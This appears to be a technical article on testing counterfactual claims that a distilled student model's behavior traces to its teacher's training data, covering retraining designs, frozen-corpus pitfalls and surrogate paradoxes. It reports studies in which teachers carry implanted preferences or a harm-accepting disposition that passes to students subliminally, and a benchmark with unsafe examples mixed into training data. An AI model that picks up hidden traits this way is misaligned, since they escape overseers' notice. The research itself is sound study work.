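# Counterfactual tests of claims that trace a student model's behavior to its teacher's training data

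## Teacher models, student models and claims about where behavior comes from

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small, cheap model that does much of what a large one does. With language models, the teacher often writes answers or worked solutions, and the student trains on that text. Students pick up skills this way, but they can also pick up habits and errors, and people then want to know where the habits and errors came from.

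A chained attribution claim is a claim that certain data in the teacher's training set caused a behavior of the student. An invented example is "the student recommends product X because of 2,000 forum posts in the teacher's training set". Such a claim is hard to check because the student may never have trained on any of those posts. The direct test is to retrain the teacher without the posts, have it produce its outputs again, train a new student on those outputs and compare the new student with the original. This takes a lot of compute.

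### The pipeline

In the simplest case a developer trains a teacher T on a dataset D. The teacher then produces a synthetic corpus C, which is the text or labels on which the student will train, after any filtering. Training on C gives the student S:

D → T → C → S

Each arrow is a link, one causal step of the pipeline: data to teacher, teacher to synthetic corpus, and synthetic corpus to student. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr et al., 2023) uses essentially this chain to study how well distillation hides a teacher's private data. It separates the inputs someone chose for the teacher from the outputs the teacher gave, whereas C includes both. Removing the forum posts from D changes the outputs but normally leaves the inputs unchanged.

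The diagram leaves out other things that shape S. The student usually starts as a pretrained model with its own training set, so it may have favored product X before distillation began. People's choices of prompts and filter also affect S. The teacher and student can also share training data. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained both on the same dataset. In that setup, the 2,000 posts would reach the student directly as inputs, as well as through the teacher.

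### Soft and hard distillation

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. A student can train on the teacher's probabilities or on the tokens drawn. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, call the probabilities soft labels and the drawn tokens hard labels.

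In soft distillation on fixed inputs, the developer chooses a body of text beforehand, runs the teacher over it, and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every position. If p(v) is the teacher's probability of token v and q(v) is the student's, training usually minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)), summed over the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. In hard distillation, the teacher writes the text and the student trains on it as it would on any other text, minimizing −log q(w) for each token w that the teacher wrote.

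Suppose a sentence begins "For a small kitchen I would buy", and the teacher gives product X a probability of 60 percent, product Y 30 percent and everything else 10 percent. A soft-distilled student trains on those probabilities, while a hard-distilled student trains on a single continuation, most likely X. Averaged over unlimited samples of the teacher's writing, the two objectives are equivalent, because they differ only by a constant that depends on the teacher, as Wang and colleagues note. With the finite data used in practice, the two methods can produce different students.

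With soft distillation on fixed inputs, removing the forum posts from D changes the probabilities the student is trained to match, but not the text they are attached to. With hard distillation, it can also change the text, because one different token early in an answer can change the rest of the answer. Soft distillation also requires access to the teacher's probabilities or logits (the raw scores behind them). *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out that many closed models' interfaces do not expose these, so a developer who distills someone else's closed model often has to use hard distillation.

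The Ministral 3 family of small open-weight models is a current example of training on soft labels. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the models, with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, learn during pretraining to match the logits of a 24-billion-parameter parent, Mistral Small 3.1, on a prepared mixture of text and images. They fit the chain above imperfectly because they start as pruned copies of the parent, made by removing layers and narrowing the rest. Traces of the parent's training data could therefore reach them through the copied weights, without passing through any labels. A later fine-tuning stage also uses a different teacher, Mistral Medium 3.

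*TUDUM* (2026) describes a project that used hard distillation to teach the open model Qwen3.5-27B to reason in Turkish. A DeepSeek-V3.2 teacher wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and the developers kept those that passed checks on prompt quality, reasoning language and correctness. These solutions formed the largest part of a fine-tuning set of 15,991 examples. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, judged the answers in the science and code examples. Its verdicts partly determined what the student trained on, so Kimi-K2.5's own training data could in principle also influence the student.

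Filters vary widely between projects. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes two corpora, Bespoke-Stratos-17k and OpenThoughts3. The makers of the first strictly checked the teacher's math answers and ran its code against tests, while the makers of the second did not verify answers. A filter that checks only correctness would probably let through a brief favorable remark about product X.

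Distillation can also be on-policy, where the student writes the text during its own training and the teacher scores it, so the corpus depends on both models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses this method alongside hard distillation.

### What training-data attribution estimates

Training-data attribution is the business of estimating how a model would differ had some of its training data been absent. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the textbook definition. Choose a measurement m, train one model on all the data and another on the data minus some examples R, and the influence of R is

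m(model trained on D) − m(model trained on D without R).

In the running example, m could be the share of shopping questions that the teacher answers with product X. If that share were 40 percent with the forum posts and 25 percent without them, the posts' influence would be 15 percentage points.

Getting the second number takes another training run, and retraining a large language model for every suspicious batch of documents is too expensive. Attribution methods therefore estimate the number from existing models. Some score a training document by how closely the model's internal representation of it resembles its representation of the answer in question. Others use gradients to estimate how the model's parameters would change if the document counted for slightly less in training. To test either kind of method, it is enough to know that its output is a prediction about a training run that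 did not take place.

Such predictions can fail for ordinary reasons. In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, a report on the uses and feasibility of these methods, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) observe that removing a document that closely resembles an answer can leave the answer unchanged. They also note that influence functions, the best-known gradient method, rest on assumptions, such as that there is a single best solution and that training reaches it. These assumptions generally do not hold for large neural networks.

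Another difficulty is that different methods may estimate different quantities. Methods often rank the same training examples in incompatible ways, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that much of this disagreement is not error. Each method fixes a behavior to measure, a change to the data and a training process that turns that change into a new model. Two methods that fix these differently estimate different quantities and may both be right. An estimate therefore needs to be compared with a reference for the same quantity. In the running example, a score for how much the forum posts affect the teacher's loss on some sentence does not by itself measure how much they affect how often the student recommends product X.

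Retraining supplies the reference. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, call this kind of intervention the gold standard, even though the purpose of their own method is to avoid the expense. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) includes a compact version of such a check. Its training data contain altered facts, with Canada standing where Italy should be, for instance. The testers remove the ten examples that a method ranks highest for each entity, retrain on the remainder, and count how often the model still gives the altered answer. If the method picked the right examples, the count should fall. (A more demanding check, the linear datamodeling score or LDS, compares predictions with the results of retraining on many random subsets.)

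Chance complicates retraining. The software shuffles the data into batches, and a model trained from scratch starts from random weights. A seed is the number that fixes these choices. Two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models, sometimes with noticeably different behavior, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a finished model as one draw from a distribution of models that the same data could have produced. *f-INE* (2025) shows that attribution scores also shift with the order of the training examples. In a distillation pipeline, the teacher's training, the sampling of its text and the student's training each have a seed. If a student retrained without the forum posts recommends product X less often, the cause may be the removal of the posts or a chance difference between runs.

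### What the running example asserts

The claim about product X is that the posts made the teacher favor the product, that this preference carried over into the synthetic corpus and remained after filtering, and that the student learned it from that corpus. Evidence that only appears to support this claim is easy to find. The posts may be in the teacher's training set and praise the product, even though the teacher would have favored it without them because of ten thousand reviews elsewhere in the data. Or the teacher's preference may come from the posts, while the student's comes from its own pretraining.

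Searching the synthetic corpus for the product's name cannot establish whether the claim is true. Tang and colleagues study subliminal learning, in which a student inherits a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data as well as the preferences it displays. So the claim could be true even if the corpus never mentions product X. Frequent mentions would not confirm it either, because they might have appeared without the posts. Saying that the student behaves as it does "because of" the posts is a claim about what a different student would have done, and that other student has to be specified carefully.

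### Who would want the claim checked

The student's developer might just want the recommendations to stop. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a search for the cause of a similarly unwanted behavior. The company's models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, and investigators traced the habit to a reward signal that scored creature metaphors too highly during reinforcement learning. They also found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5, and OpenAI describes a loop in which model-written text goes back into training and strengthens the habit. The company removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. It doesn't report comparing training runs with and without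 the suspected cause, which seems reasonable for a harmless habit. But if investigators had blamed fantasy forums in the pretraining data, deleting them would probably have had no effect. In the case of product X, if a test confirmed the claim, the developer would know to drop the posts from the next teacher's training data or regenerate the corpus without their influence. If the test refuted it, the developer would know to examine the prompts, the filter and the student's own pretraining.

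An auditor is more likely to test somebody else's explanation. Suppose a regulator suspects paid promotion and the company blames the forum posts. If students of a teacher trained without the posts recommend product X just as often, the company's explanation fails and the auditor has reason to ask about deliberate tuning. If the recommendations drop, the auditor also knows that deleting the posts works as a remedy, at least for that pipeline.

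Data owners want payment or control. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists pricing among the uses of attribution, along with governance, auditing and debugging, and Cheng and colleagues discuss royalties for the people whose data a model draws on. The forum's owner could use a confirmed claim to ask for payment, or to argue that withdrawing the posts from D is pointless while students of the old teacher remain on sale. To set a price, the owner would need to know how large the effect is as well as whether it exists.

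These parties differ greatly in their ability to find out. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) distinguish model developers, who hold the model and know how they trained it, from external attributors, who usually have neither the model's details nor the computing power to retrain it. Developers also keep their training data private because of concerns about competition, legal liability and privacy, as Cheng and colleagues explain. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary is unlikely to list 2,000 particular posts. In a pipeline like the Turkish one, where the teacher and student come from different organizations, even the student's developer has only an outsider's access to D.

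### Finding the teacher is a different question

Public arguments about distillation are often about which teacher a student learned from. For example, DeepSeek's researchers said that their R1 model had not learned by copying text from rival models, as Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) call the technical problem teacher model attribution. They try to identify a student's teacher from a short list of candidates by using patterns in the student's writing, such as recurring sequences of parts of speech. Providers have an interest in the answer because distilling their models may breach their terms of service.

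The claim about product X depends on what the teacher would have produced if the 2,000 forum posts had been missing from its training set. The developer in the running example already knows which model was the teacher, but that doesn't settle the claim. Showing that the posts were in the training set doesn't settle it either. Jagielski and colleagues study attacks that use a student's predictions to infer whether a particular record was in the teacher's training data. A successful attack on one of the forum posts would show that the teacher trained on it and that this training left a detectable trace in the student, but the trace might be unrelated to what the student recommends.

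## Removing data from the teacher: what exactly is being compared

Testing the claim about product X requires a student whose teacher never trained on the 2,000 forum posts. Two people could reasonably build different students that fit this description, so the comparison needs to be defined before anyone pays for the training runs.

### The target as a formula

D is still the teacher's full training set and R the posts, but m(S) is now the share of shopping questions that student S answers with product X. With the whole pipeline rerun in each case, the effect of the posts is

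Δ(R) = E[m(S) when the teacher trains on D] − E[m(S) when the teacher trains on D without R].

E is the average over all the seeds in the pipeline. If students recommend product X 40 percent of the time on average when their teachers trained on the posts, and 28 percent when their teachers did not, Δ(R) is 12 percentage points.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues call a difference of averages like this mean influence. They define it for the model that trained on the data, whereas here m measures the student, one step further down the pipeline. They also point out that an average can miss some effects. In their small regression example, removing one training point shifts the average prediction the most, while removing another barely changes the average but makes the predictions vary far more from run to run. Something similar could happen with product X. Suppose every student recommends it 40 percent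 of the time when the posts are in D, but without them half the students recommend it 80 percent of the time and half never do. Δ(R) would be zero although the posts clearly matter. Most people who make such a claim probably mean the average, but a tester should look at the individual students too.

Δ(R) also describes the pipeline, and the student someone complained about is only one draw from it. An effect of 12 points means the posts make this pipeline produce students that recommend product X more. It is weaker evidence about what that student would have done without the posts.

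### What has to stay the same

The formula doesn't specify whether the tester should delete the posts, replace them or rewrite them. Deleting them slightly reduces the amount of text the teacher is trained on, especially text about shopping. Replacing them with 2,000 posts from the same forum about other products keeps the amount and style of the text the same. Rewriting them without the praise for product X changes even less. These choices give different values of Δ(R), and each can be right for some version of the claim. Deletion best fits the claim that the student behaves as it does because of the posts, while rewriting fits the claim that it does so because the posts praise the product.

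Tang and colleagues used replacement in their experiments with soft labels. They gave teachers a preference for an animal by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents about how much people love that animal. Each control student learned from a placebo teacher, which was the same base model fine-tuned on synthetic documents that mention no animals. This design ensures that the side effects of fine-tuning on synthetic documents are present in both arms. With deletion, a matched control that removes 2,000 random posts serves a similar purpose.

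Experimenters must also choose whether to keep the number of updates or the number of passes over the data equal after a deletion. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, kept the number of updates equal when they deleted tasks from the training set of a small model that makes predictions about tables. They trained the model for 30,000 updates on batches of four tasks, so each of the 5,000 training tasks came up 24 times on average. After they deleted 250 tasks, the others came up about 25 times. Keeping the number of passes equal would have made training 5 percent shorter. The choice hardly matters when 2,000 posts are removed from a pretraining set of billions of documents, but it could matter when they are removed from a fine-tuning set of 20,000 examples.

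The prompts should be the same in both arms. This is easy if the developers wrote them before seeing any of the teacher's answers. If they chose the prompts after reading some of those answers, the prompts depend on D, and the tester has to decide whether to choose them again for the teacher trained without D.

Filters are harder to account for because they work on what the teacher wrote, so removing the posts can change which answers survive as well as what they contain. In *Imprinting* (2026), Tang and Yen eliminated the effect on which questions survive. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid such risks. These two versions, the unmodified model and a control version served as teachers, and all four answered science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every teacher had answered it correctly at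 least once, so the corpora covered identical questions and contained only correct answers. They trained students on each corpus with the same procedure. A Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm in 59 percent of the test scenarios, against 31 percent for a student of the harm-accepting one. The choice of questions cannot explain that gap, so it must come from how the teachers wrote their answers.

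That is a good design for finding out what answers can transmit to a student. But for the claim about product X, the filter is part of the pipeline, so the tester should apply the same filtering rule separately to each teacher's output. If the posts affect the student partly by making certain answers more likely to pass the filter, that is part of their effect.

Finally, the students in both arms should start from the same pretrained model, train in the same way and answer the same test questions. The one exception is when the student's starting model was itself trained on the posts.

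### Replaying old data and collecting new data

Regenerating a corpus takes time and money, so a tester might want to retrain the teacher but keep the old corpus. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, studies the general form of this shortcut, for a learner whose behavior affects its later training data. To find the effect of one past observation, one can reduce its weight and then either train the changed learner on the same later data, which Rege calls replay, or let it collect new data from that point on.

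Rege proves that for small changes in weight, the effect with newly collected data equals the average replay effect plus a correction for the change in which later data the learner is likely to receive. The correction is zero if the later data do not depend on the learner. This is the case in ordinary training on a fixed dataset, so most work on attribution can ignore the correction.

A two-armed bandit distinguishes them. In this standard toy problem, a learner chooses between two levers and may receive a reward. It pulls lever A with probability p and lever B otherwise. After a reward, it shifts the log-odds of p toward the lever it pulled. The shift is a step size divided by the probability it had given that lever, so a reward from an unlikely choice counts for more.

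Suppose p starts at 1/4, and the learner pulls A and gets a reward. With the step size in Rege's proof, (ln 3)/4, the log-odds rise by ln 3, so p becomes 1/2. The learner then plays one more round. Did the first reward raise or lower the final value of p?

Rege shows that replay and new collection can give opposite answers when the weight of the first reward changes slightly. Putting numbers into the update rule shows that the same thing happens when that reward is ignored completely. Suppose the step size in the second round is 2 and both levers always pay. If the first reward is counted, the learner pulls A or B with equal probability and ends at p = 0.982 or p = 0.018, which average 0.50. If it is ignored, the learner enters the second round with p = 1/4.

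Under replay, the second-round pulls stay evenly split between A and B, as they were originally. The learner's final p is then 0.999 or 0.023, which averages 0.511. By this measure, the first reward lowered the final p by about one percentage point. But a learner with p = 1/4 would pull A only a quarter of the time. If it makes its own second pull, its final p averages 0.267, so the first reward raised p by about 23 points.

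The small negative effect comes from the update rule, which gives a lever a bigger boost when the learner was unlikely to pull it. The large positive effect comes from changes in which lever the learner pulls, and replay keeps those choices fixed.

Knowing more about replay does not solve the problem in general. Rege constructs a family of cases in which the learner's final state equals its last observation, regardless of its earlier state. Replay shows no effect of the earlier data in these cases because the last observation is already fixed in the log. The true influence is γ/4, where γ measures how strongly the last observation depends on the learner's earlier state. Since γ can be any number, the true influence could be large and positive, large and negative, or zero, and replay would give the same result.

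### Why a frozen corpus gives exactly zero

A distillation pipeline has the same structure as that last construction. The student's training depends on the corpus C, the student's starting weights and the student's seed. If the posts can reach the student only through C, then retraining the teacher while keeping C leaves everything that goes into the student's training unchanged. For any fixed corpus c,

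E[m(S) when the teacher trains on D and C = c] − E[m(S) when the teacher trains on D without R and C = c] = 0.

This holds whether the posts had no effect or caused every recommendation of product X. With the same student seed and fully repeatable computation, the tester would be running the same student training twice. If the seeds differ, a two-point difference between the students is noise.

This result is familiar from mediation analysis, the study of effects that pass through intermediate variables. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the controlled direct effect as the average effect of a treatment when the intermediate variable is fixed at a chosen value, and notes that this quantity cannot capture the indirect effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) explains that this is because holding the intermediate variables constant cuts every path except the direct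 one. The chain D → T → C → S has no direct path from the teacher's data to the student, so the controlled direct effect is zero.

A frozen-corpus test therefore cannot support or refute a chained claim in this setting, so the tester has to regenerate the corpus. If a company announces that it deleted the posts, retrained its models and saw no change in the student, that result is evidence about the claim only if the company also replaced the old corpus with a regenerated one.

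Regeneration requires new text from the new teacher in hard distillation, but only new probabilities in soft distillation on fixed inputs. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text as it trains, so there may be no finished corpus to keep. A different teacher produces a different student after the first update, and that student writes different text for the next one. A tester who saved all the old student's text and only had the new teacher rescore it would capture part of the effect but miss the change in what the student writes.

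Rege's result for the bandit suggests that this partial test may be good enough there. If the learning rate is small and p stays away from 0 and 1, the gap between replay and new collection shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Something similar might hold for on-policy distillation, where the student carries its own weights from one update to the next, but the proof covers only the bandit. The result doesn't help with an ordinary frozen corpus, because the student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights, so changing the teacher cannot affect the student once the corpus is fixed.

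### When teacher and student share a base model

The zero result depends on the posts having no other way to reach the student. If the teacher and student started from the same pretrained base model, and that model was trained on the posts, the posts can affect the student through its starting weights as well as through the corpus.

A frozen-corpus test may then give a nonzero result. If the tester retrains the base model without the posts, starts a new student from it and trains that student on the old corpus, the new student may recommend product X less often. The difference would be real, but it would come from the starting weights, while the chained claim is about what came through the teacher.

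To isolate the teacher's effect, the tester could build a new teacher on the retrained base, use it to regenerate the corpus, and start the student from the old base. But the teacher and student would then no longer share a base model, and that alone can weaken what the student picks up from the teacher.

Tang and colleagues measured how much differences in pretraining between teacher and student can weaken the transfer of a preference. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, that differ in their initial weights, in the order of their pretraining data or in both. Teachers with an implanted preference for an animal wrote number sequences, and students trained on those sequences. When teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, 97 percent of the students ended up with a higher probability of naming the animal than any control student. Among those students,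 the median increase over the matched control was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had the same initial weights but had seen their pretraining data in a different order, the figures were 47 percent and 6.0 points. When both the initial weights and the data order differed, they were 19 percent and 0.8 points.

A fall in recommendations could come from the mismatch between the two base models instead of the missing posts. To separate these causes with a matched control, the tester can retrain another base model with 2,000 random posts removed, build a teacher on it, and again start the student from the old base. Both arms then have a mismatch, but only one lacks the posts in question.

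Transfer through number sequences is an extreme case, and transfer through ordinary answers seems to depend less on a shared base. Tang and Yen trained Granite-4.1-8B, a model from a different family, on the answers of their Qwen teachers, and Granite's harm avoidance still differed by 23 points depending on the teacher. A preference for product X would presumably carry over at least as easily through text that openly recommends it. I would still want the control, because without it we can't tell how much of the drop the mismatch caused.

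### When the student also trains on the posts

The student's developer may have collected the same forum, which would put the posts in the student's own training data too. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, describe a useful way to handle such cases. They imagine that smoking causes heart attacks partly because nicotine raises blood pressure and partly because of other toxins. They split smoking into nicotine and everything else, and ask what would happen if people smoked nicotine-free cigarettes. This replaces the question of what would happen to smokers who had the blood pressure they would have had as nonsmokers, which no ordinary trial can observe.

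"The posts are in the training data" splits in the same way, into posts in the teacher's data and posts in the student's data. This split is easier to carry out than the tobacco one because a tester can edit the two datasets separately, which gives four arms. The invented figures below are the average share of shopping questions that the student answers with product X.

| | Posts in the student's own data | Posts removed from the student's own data |
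|---|---|---|
| Posts in the teacher's data | 40% | 35% |
| Posts removed from the teacher's data | 28% | 15% |

Removing the posts everywhere lowers the share from 40 to 15 percent, a total effect of 25 points. The remaining 15 percent does not depend on the posts.

The effect of the teacher's copy depends on whether the student has its own. Removing the posts from the teacher's data lowers the share by 40 − 28 = 12 points if the student has a copy and by 35 − 15 = 20 points if it does not. Removing them from the student's data lowers the share by 40 − 35 = 5 points if the teacher has a copy and by 28 − 15 = 13 points if it does not.

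The interaction is the difference between the two routes' combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* gives the standard formula, which here is 40 − 35 − 28 + 15 = −8 points. Separately, the routes add 20 and 13 points to the baseline of 15, for a sum of 33, but together they add only 25. The minus sign means that the routes overlap, since a student that has already learned to like product X from one source has less left to learn from the other.

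The claim as it stands is about the actual student, which did train on the posts, so the relevant figure is 12 points. A developer who plans to remove the posts from the next teacher's data and change nothing else should expect a drop of that size. The 20-point figure applies to a student whose own data don't include the posts. The 25-point figure is relevant to the forum's owner, who might want the posts withdrawn from both datasets.

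A frozen corpus can also mislead when the result is not zero, as these figures show. Suppose the tester removes the posts from both datasets and retrains both models, but trains the new student on the old corpus. That corpus still reflects a teacher that saw the posts, so the student ends up at 35 percent. The tester measures a drop of 5 points instead of the 25 points that a regenerated corpus would have given.

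Strong overlap between the two routes can hide the effect of each. If either copy of the posts were enough to produce the full 40 percent, removing only one would change nothing, but removing both would still lower the share to 15 percent. A tester who removed only the teacher's copy would correctly report that it made no difference to this student, but would be wrong to conclude that the teacher had passed nothing on.

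### Skipping a training stage

Some retraining experiments remove a whole stage of training, such as pretraining or a round of fine-tuning, rather than a set of posts. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) estimate how a finished model would differ if all the updates in one stage were skipped but the later stages still ran. Their method doesn't require retraining, but they checked its estimates by retraining with the stage skipped. On a dataset of face photographs with three training stages, the correlations between the estimates and the retraining results were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84.

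Skipping the student's distillation stage would show how much distillation as a whole affects its recommendations. If the share fell from 40 to 10 percent, that would be consistent with the claim about the forum posts, but equally consistent with the teacher having learned its preference from product reviews. Skipping the teacher's pretraining would remove the posts along with nearly everything else the teacher learned from.

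Skipping a stage also reduces the number of updates, so the measured effect combines the effects of the data's content and the amount of training. This suits Zhang and colleagues' question, which is about the whole stage, including settings such as its learning rate. In their setup, every stage updates the same model, and skipping one leaves the data for later stages unchanged. In a distillation pipeline, skipping a stage of the teacher's training would also require regenerating the corpus that the teacher produces for the student.

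### Deleting items from the synthetic corpus

Bouadi and colleagues instead remove data from the training set of the model they test, a fixed corpus of 5,000 artificial prediction tasks. They score the tasks with an attribution method, delete the highest-scoring ones, retrain the model and test it on 22 real datasets. Like Δ(R), their measure of the effect is a difference averaged over seeds.

Deleting the top 5 percent of tasks, as ranked by influence functions, lowered the model's average score by 0.013 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deleting random sets of the same size lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across four such sets. The difference was smaller when 10 percent of tasks were deleted, with a drop of 0.012 for the top-ranked tasks and 0.004 for random ones. The effects are modest, but the comparison with random deletion is reasonable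 evidence that the ranking identified tasks that mattered.

This tests the link from the synthetic corpus to the model trained on it. It cannot test anything earlier, because the tasks came from a generator with adjustable settings rather than a trained teacher, so there was no teacher data to remove.

A tester could do the same with product X by deleting every answer that mentions it and retraining the student. If the student then recommended X less often, those answers would have contributed to its recommendations. But the teacher might have written them without the forum posts, so the result would not show whether the posts led to them. Deletion also leaves some prompts without answers, whereas a teacher that had never seen the posts would have answered those prompts differently.

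The differences between two teachers' answers can also be too scattered to delete. Tang and Yen found that their harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2 percent of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". When they left those positions out of the students' training, the gap in harm avoidance fell from 23 points to 10 between the two Granite students and from 28 to 20 between the two Qwen students. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not shrink the Granite gap and barely changed the Qwen one. So a good part of the gap came from small wording choices in answers that had nothing to do with safety.

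## Why checking each step does not check the whole chain

Deleting answers from the synthetic corpus tests one link. A tester could check the earlier links separately, by retraining the teacher without the forum posts and looking at what it writes. With both results in hand, it is tempting to argue as follows:

1. Removing the posts from the teacher's data measurably changes the synthetic corpus.
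2. Changing the synthetic corpus measurably changes how often the student recommends product X.
3. So the posts changed how often the student recommends product X, as the claim says.

Suppose the tester supports the first premise by finding that 8 percent of the answers in the corpus mention product X when the teacher trained on the posts, and 5 percent when it did not. The tester then supports the second premise by editing a corpus by hand to raise mentions from 5 to 30 percent, and training a student on each version. The student that saw more mentions answers 45 percent of shopping questions with product X, compared with 20 percent for the other student.

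The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the two experiments changed the corpus in different ways. The posts raised the rate of product X mentions by 3 percentage points, in the teacher's wording and in response to whichever prompts elicited them. The tester raised it by 25 points with handwritten mentions. If every mention has the same effect and students respond in proportion to the number of mentions, the posts account for about 3 points of the student's recommendations. Otherwise, they could account for nothing, or for 20 points, or they could make the student recommend product X less.

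### Removing data from a single model

Similar gaps can appear when there is only one model. The retraining check in *DATE-LM* uses 5,473 facts. The testers picked 20 entities and altered half of the training examples about each, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. They collected test questions that the trained model always answered with the altered fact, then removed ten training examples per entity and retrained the model. The retrained Llama-3.1-8B still gave the altered answer 1 percent of the time when Grad Sim, which compares gradients, selected the examples to remove, and 27 percent of the time when BM25, a search algorithm that matches words, selected them.

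The gap suggests that Grad Sim found examples that mattered more. The drop from 100 percent is harder to interpret because the testers kept only questions that the first model always answered with the altered fact. A model retrained on all the data might have answered some of them differently. Retraining with ten random examples removed per entity would have measured this, but the results don't include that test.

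Another *DATE-LM* task mixed 66 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations. Wildguard, a safety classifier, picked out the unsafe ones better than the attribution method LESS. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Wildguard scored 0.93 and LESS scored 0.72 with the small model Pythia-1B. For each method, *DATE-LM* then removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. Before any removal, 74 percent of Pythia-1B's answers to unsafe prompts got the worst possible safety score. The figure was 58 percent after LESS's removals and 80 percent after Wildguard's. *DATE-LM* repeated the questioning five times but not the training, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, retraining was needed to show that the better detector had not produced the safer model.

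### When both links are positive and the whole effect is negative

Medical researchers know this problem because they often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, when the outcome they care about takes years to appear. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved the drug, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

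The drug might have harmed patients in some way unrelated to heart rhythm. But the paradox can occur even if the treatment acts only through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a numerical example based on such drugs, involving two groups of patients. The table gives effects in percentage points, and higher values are better for both the surrogate and the outcome.

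| | Treatment's effect on surrogate | Surrogate's effect on outcome | Treatment's effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group (70%) | +97 | +1 | +1.0 |
| Smaller group (30%) | −19 | +98 | −18.6 |
| Everyone | +62.2 | +30.1 | −4.9 |

The treatment greatly improves the surrogate in the larger group, where the surrogate hardly affects the outcome, but worsens it in the smaller group, where the outcome depends almost entirely on the surrogate. On average, the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment does harm overall.

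Something similar could happen with product X if the forum praises it as a collector's item but calls it poor value for money. A teacher trained on the posts might mention it much more in chats about hobbies and slightly less in buying advice. If the student learns what to recommend mainly from buying advice, the posts would increase mentions of X in the corpus but reduce how often the student recommends it.

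Yin and colleagues note that multiplying the two average effects gives the right answer when no hidden factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Here the product is 0.622 × 0.301, or about 19 points, which is in the wrong direction. They also derive how strong the second link must be to rule out a reversal, given the data a researcher would have. In this example, the second link would have to exceed 37 points, but it is only 30.

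*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging a surrogate. Might the treatment harm the outcome by another route? Might something else explain the association between surrogate and outcome? Might the treatment change the surrogate in some people, while the outcome depends on the surrogate in others? In a distillation experiment, the tester can address the first by keeping the posts out of the student's other training data, and the second by controlling the corpus. The third problem remains even if the tester runs both link experiments perfectly.

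*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives conditions that together guarantee a positive overall effect. For product X they would be roughly these:

- Students recommend the product more often the more their corpora mention it.
- The posts shift the whole distribution of mentions upward, as well as the average.
- Among corpora with equally many mentions, those from teachers that saw the posts lead to at least as many recommendations as the others.

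To check the last condition, a tester has to train students on corpora from both kinds of teacher. This already runs the whole chain, so the tester can compare the students directly.

### Filters, thresholds and redundant sources

Two experiments can each succeed even when a filter between the steps they test blocks the effect. Suppose the developer deletes every answer that names a commercial product before training the student. The posts may make the teacher recommend product X much more often, and a student may readily copy recommendations that a tester inserts by hand. But the filter removes the teacher's recommendations, so the student never trains on them. Measuring the corpus after filtering would show that they are missing.

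A small shift in the student's probabilities can also leave its answers unchanged. Suppose the student always recommends the product to which it assigns the highest probability. The posts raise product X's probability from 34 to 38 percent, but product Y stays above 40 percent, so the student recommends Y every time with or without the posts. A tester who edits the corpus heavily enough to push X to 60 percent will see every answer change, and may wrongly conclude that the posts account for a proportionate share of that effect. If X had started just below Y, the same 4-point shift could have changed every answer.

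Redundancy within the teacher's data can hide an effect, just as it can when the teacher and student each have a copy of the posts. Suppose the teacher's data also contain 10,000 favorable reviews, and either source is enough to produce the student's preference. Removing only the posts changes the corpus, perhaps because the teacher stops using the forum's slang, but the student recommends product X as often as before. The same happens if only the reviews are removed. Someone who adds up the two results would wrongly conclude that the sources together have no effect.

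### Testing predictions about many removals

Attribution methods predict the effects of many possible removals, so it makes sense to test them on more than one. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for this purpose. An attribution method first gives every training example a score for its effect on some output. The tester then draws many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and does two things with each:

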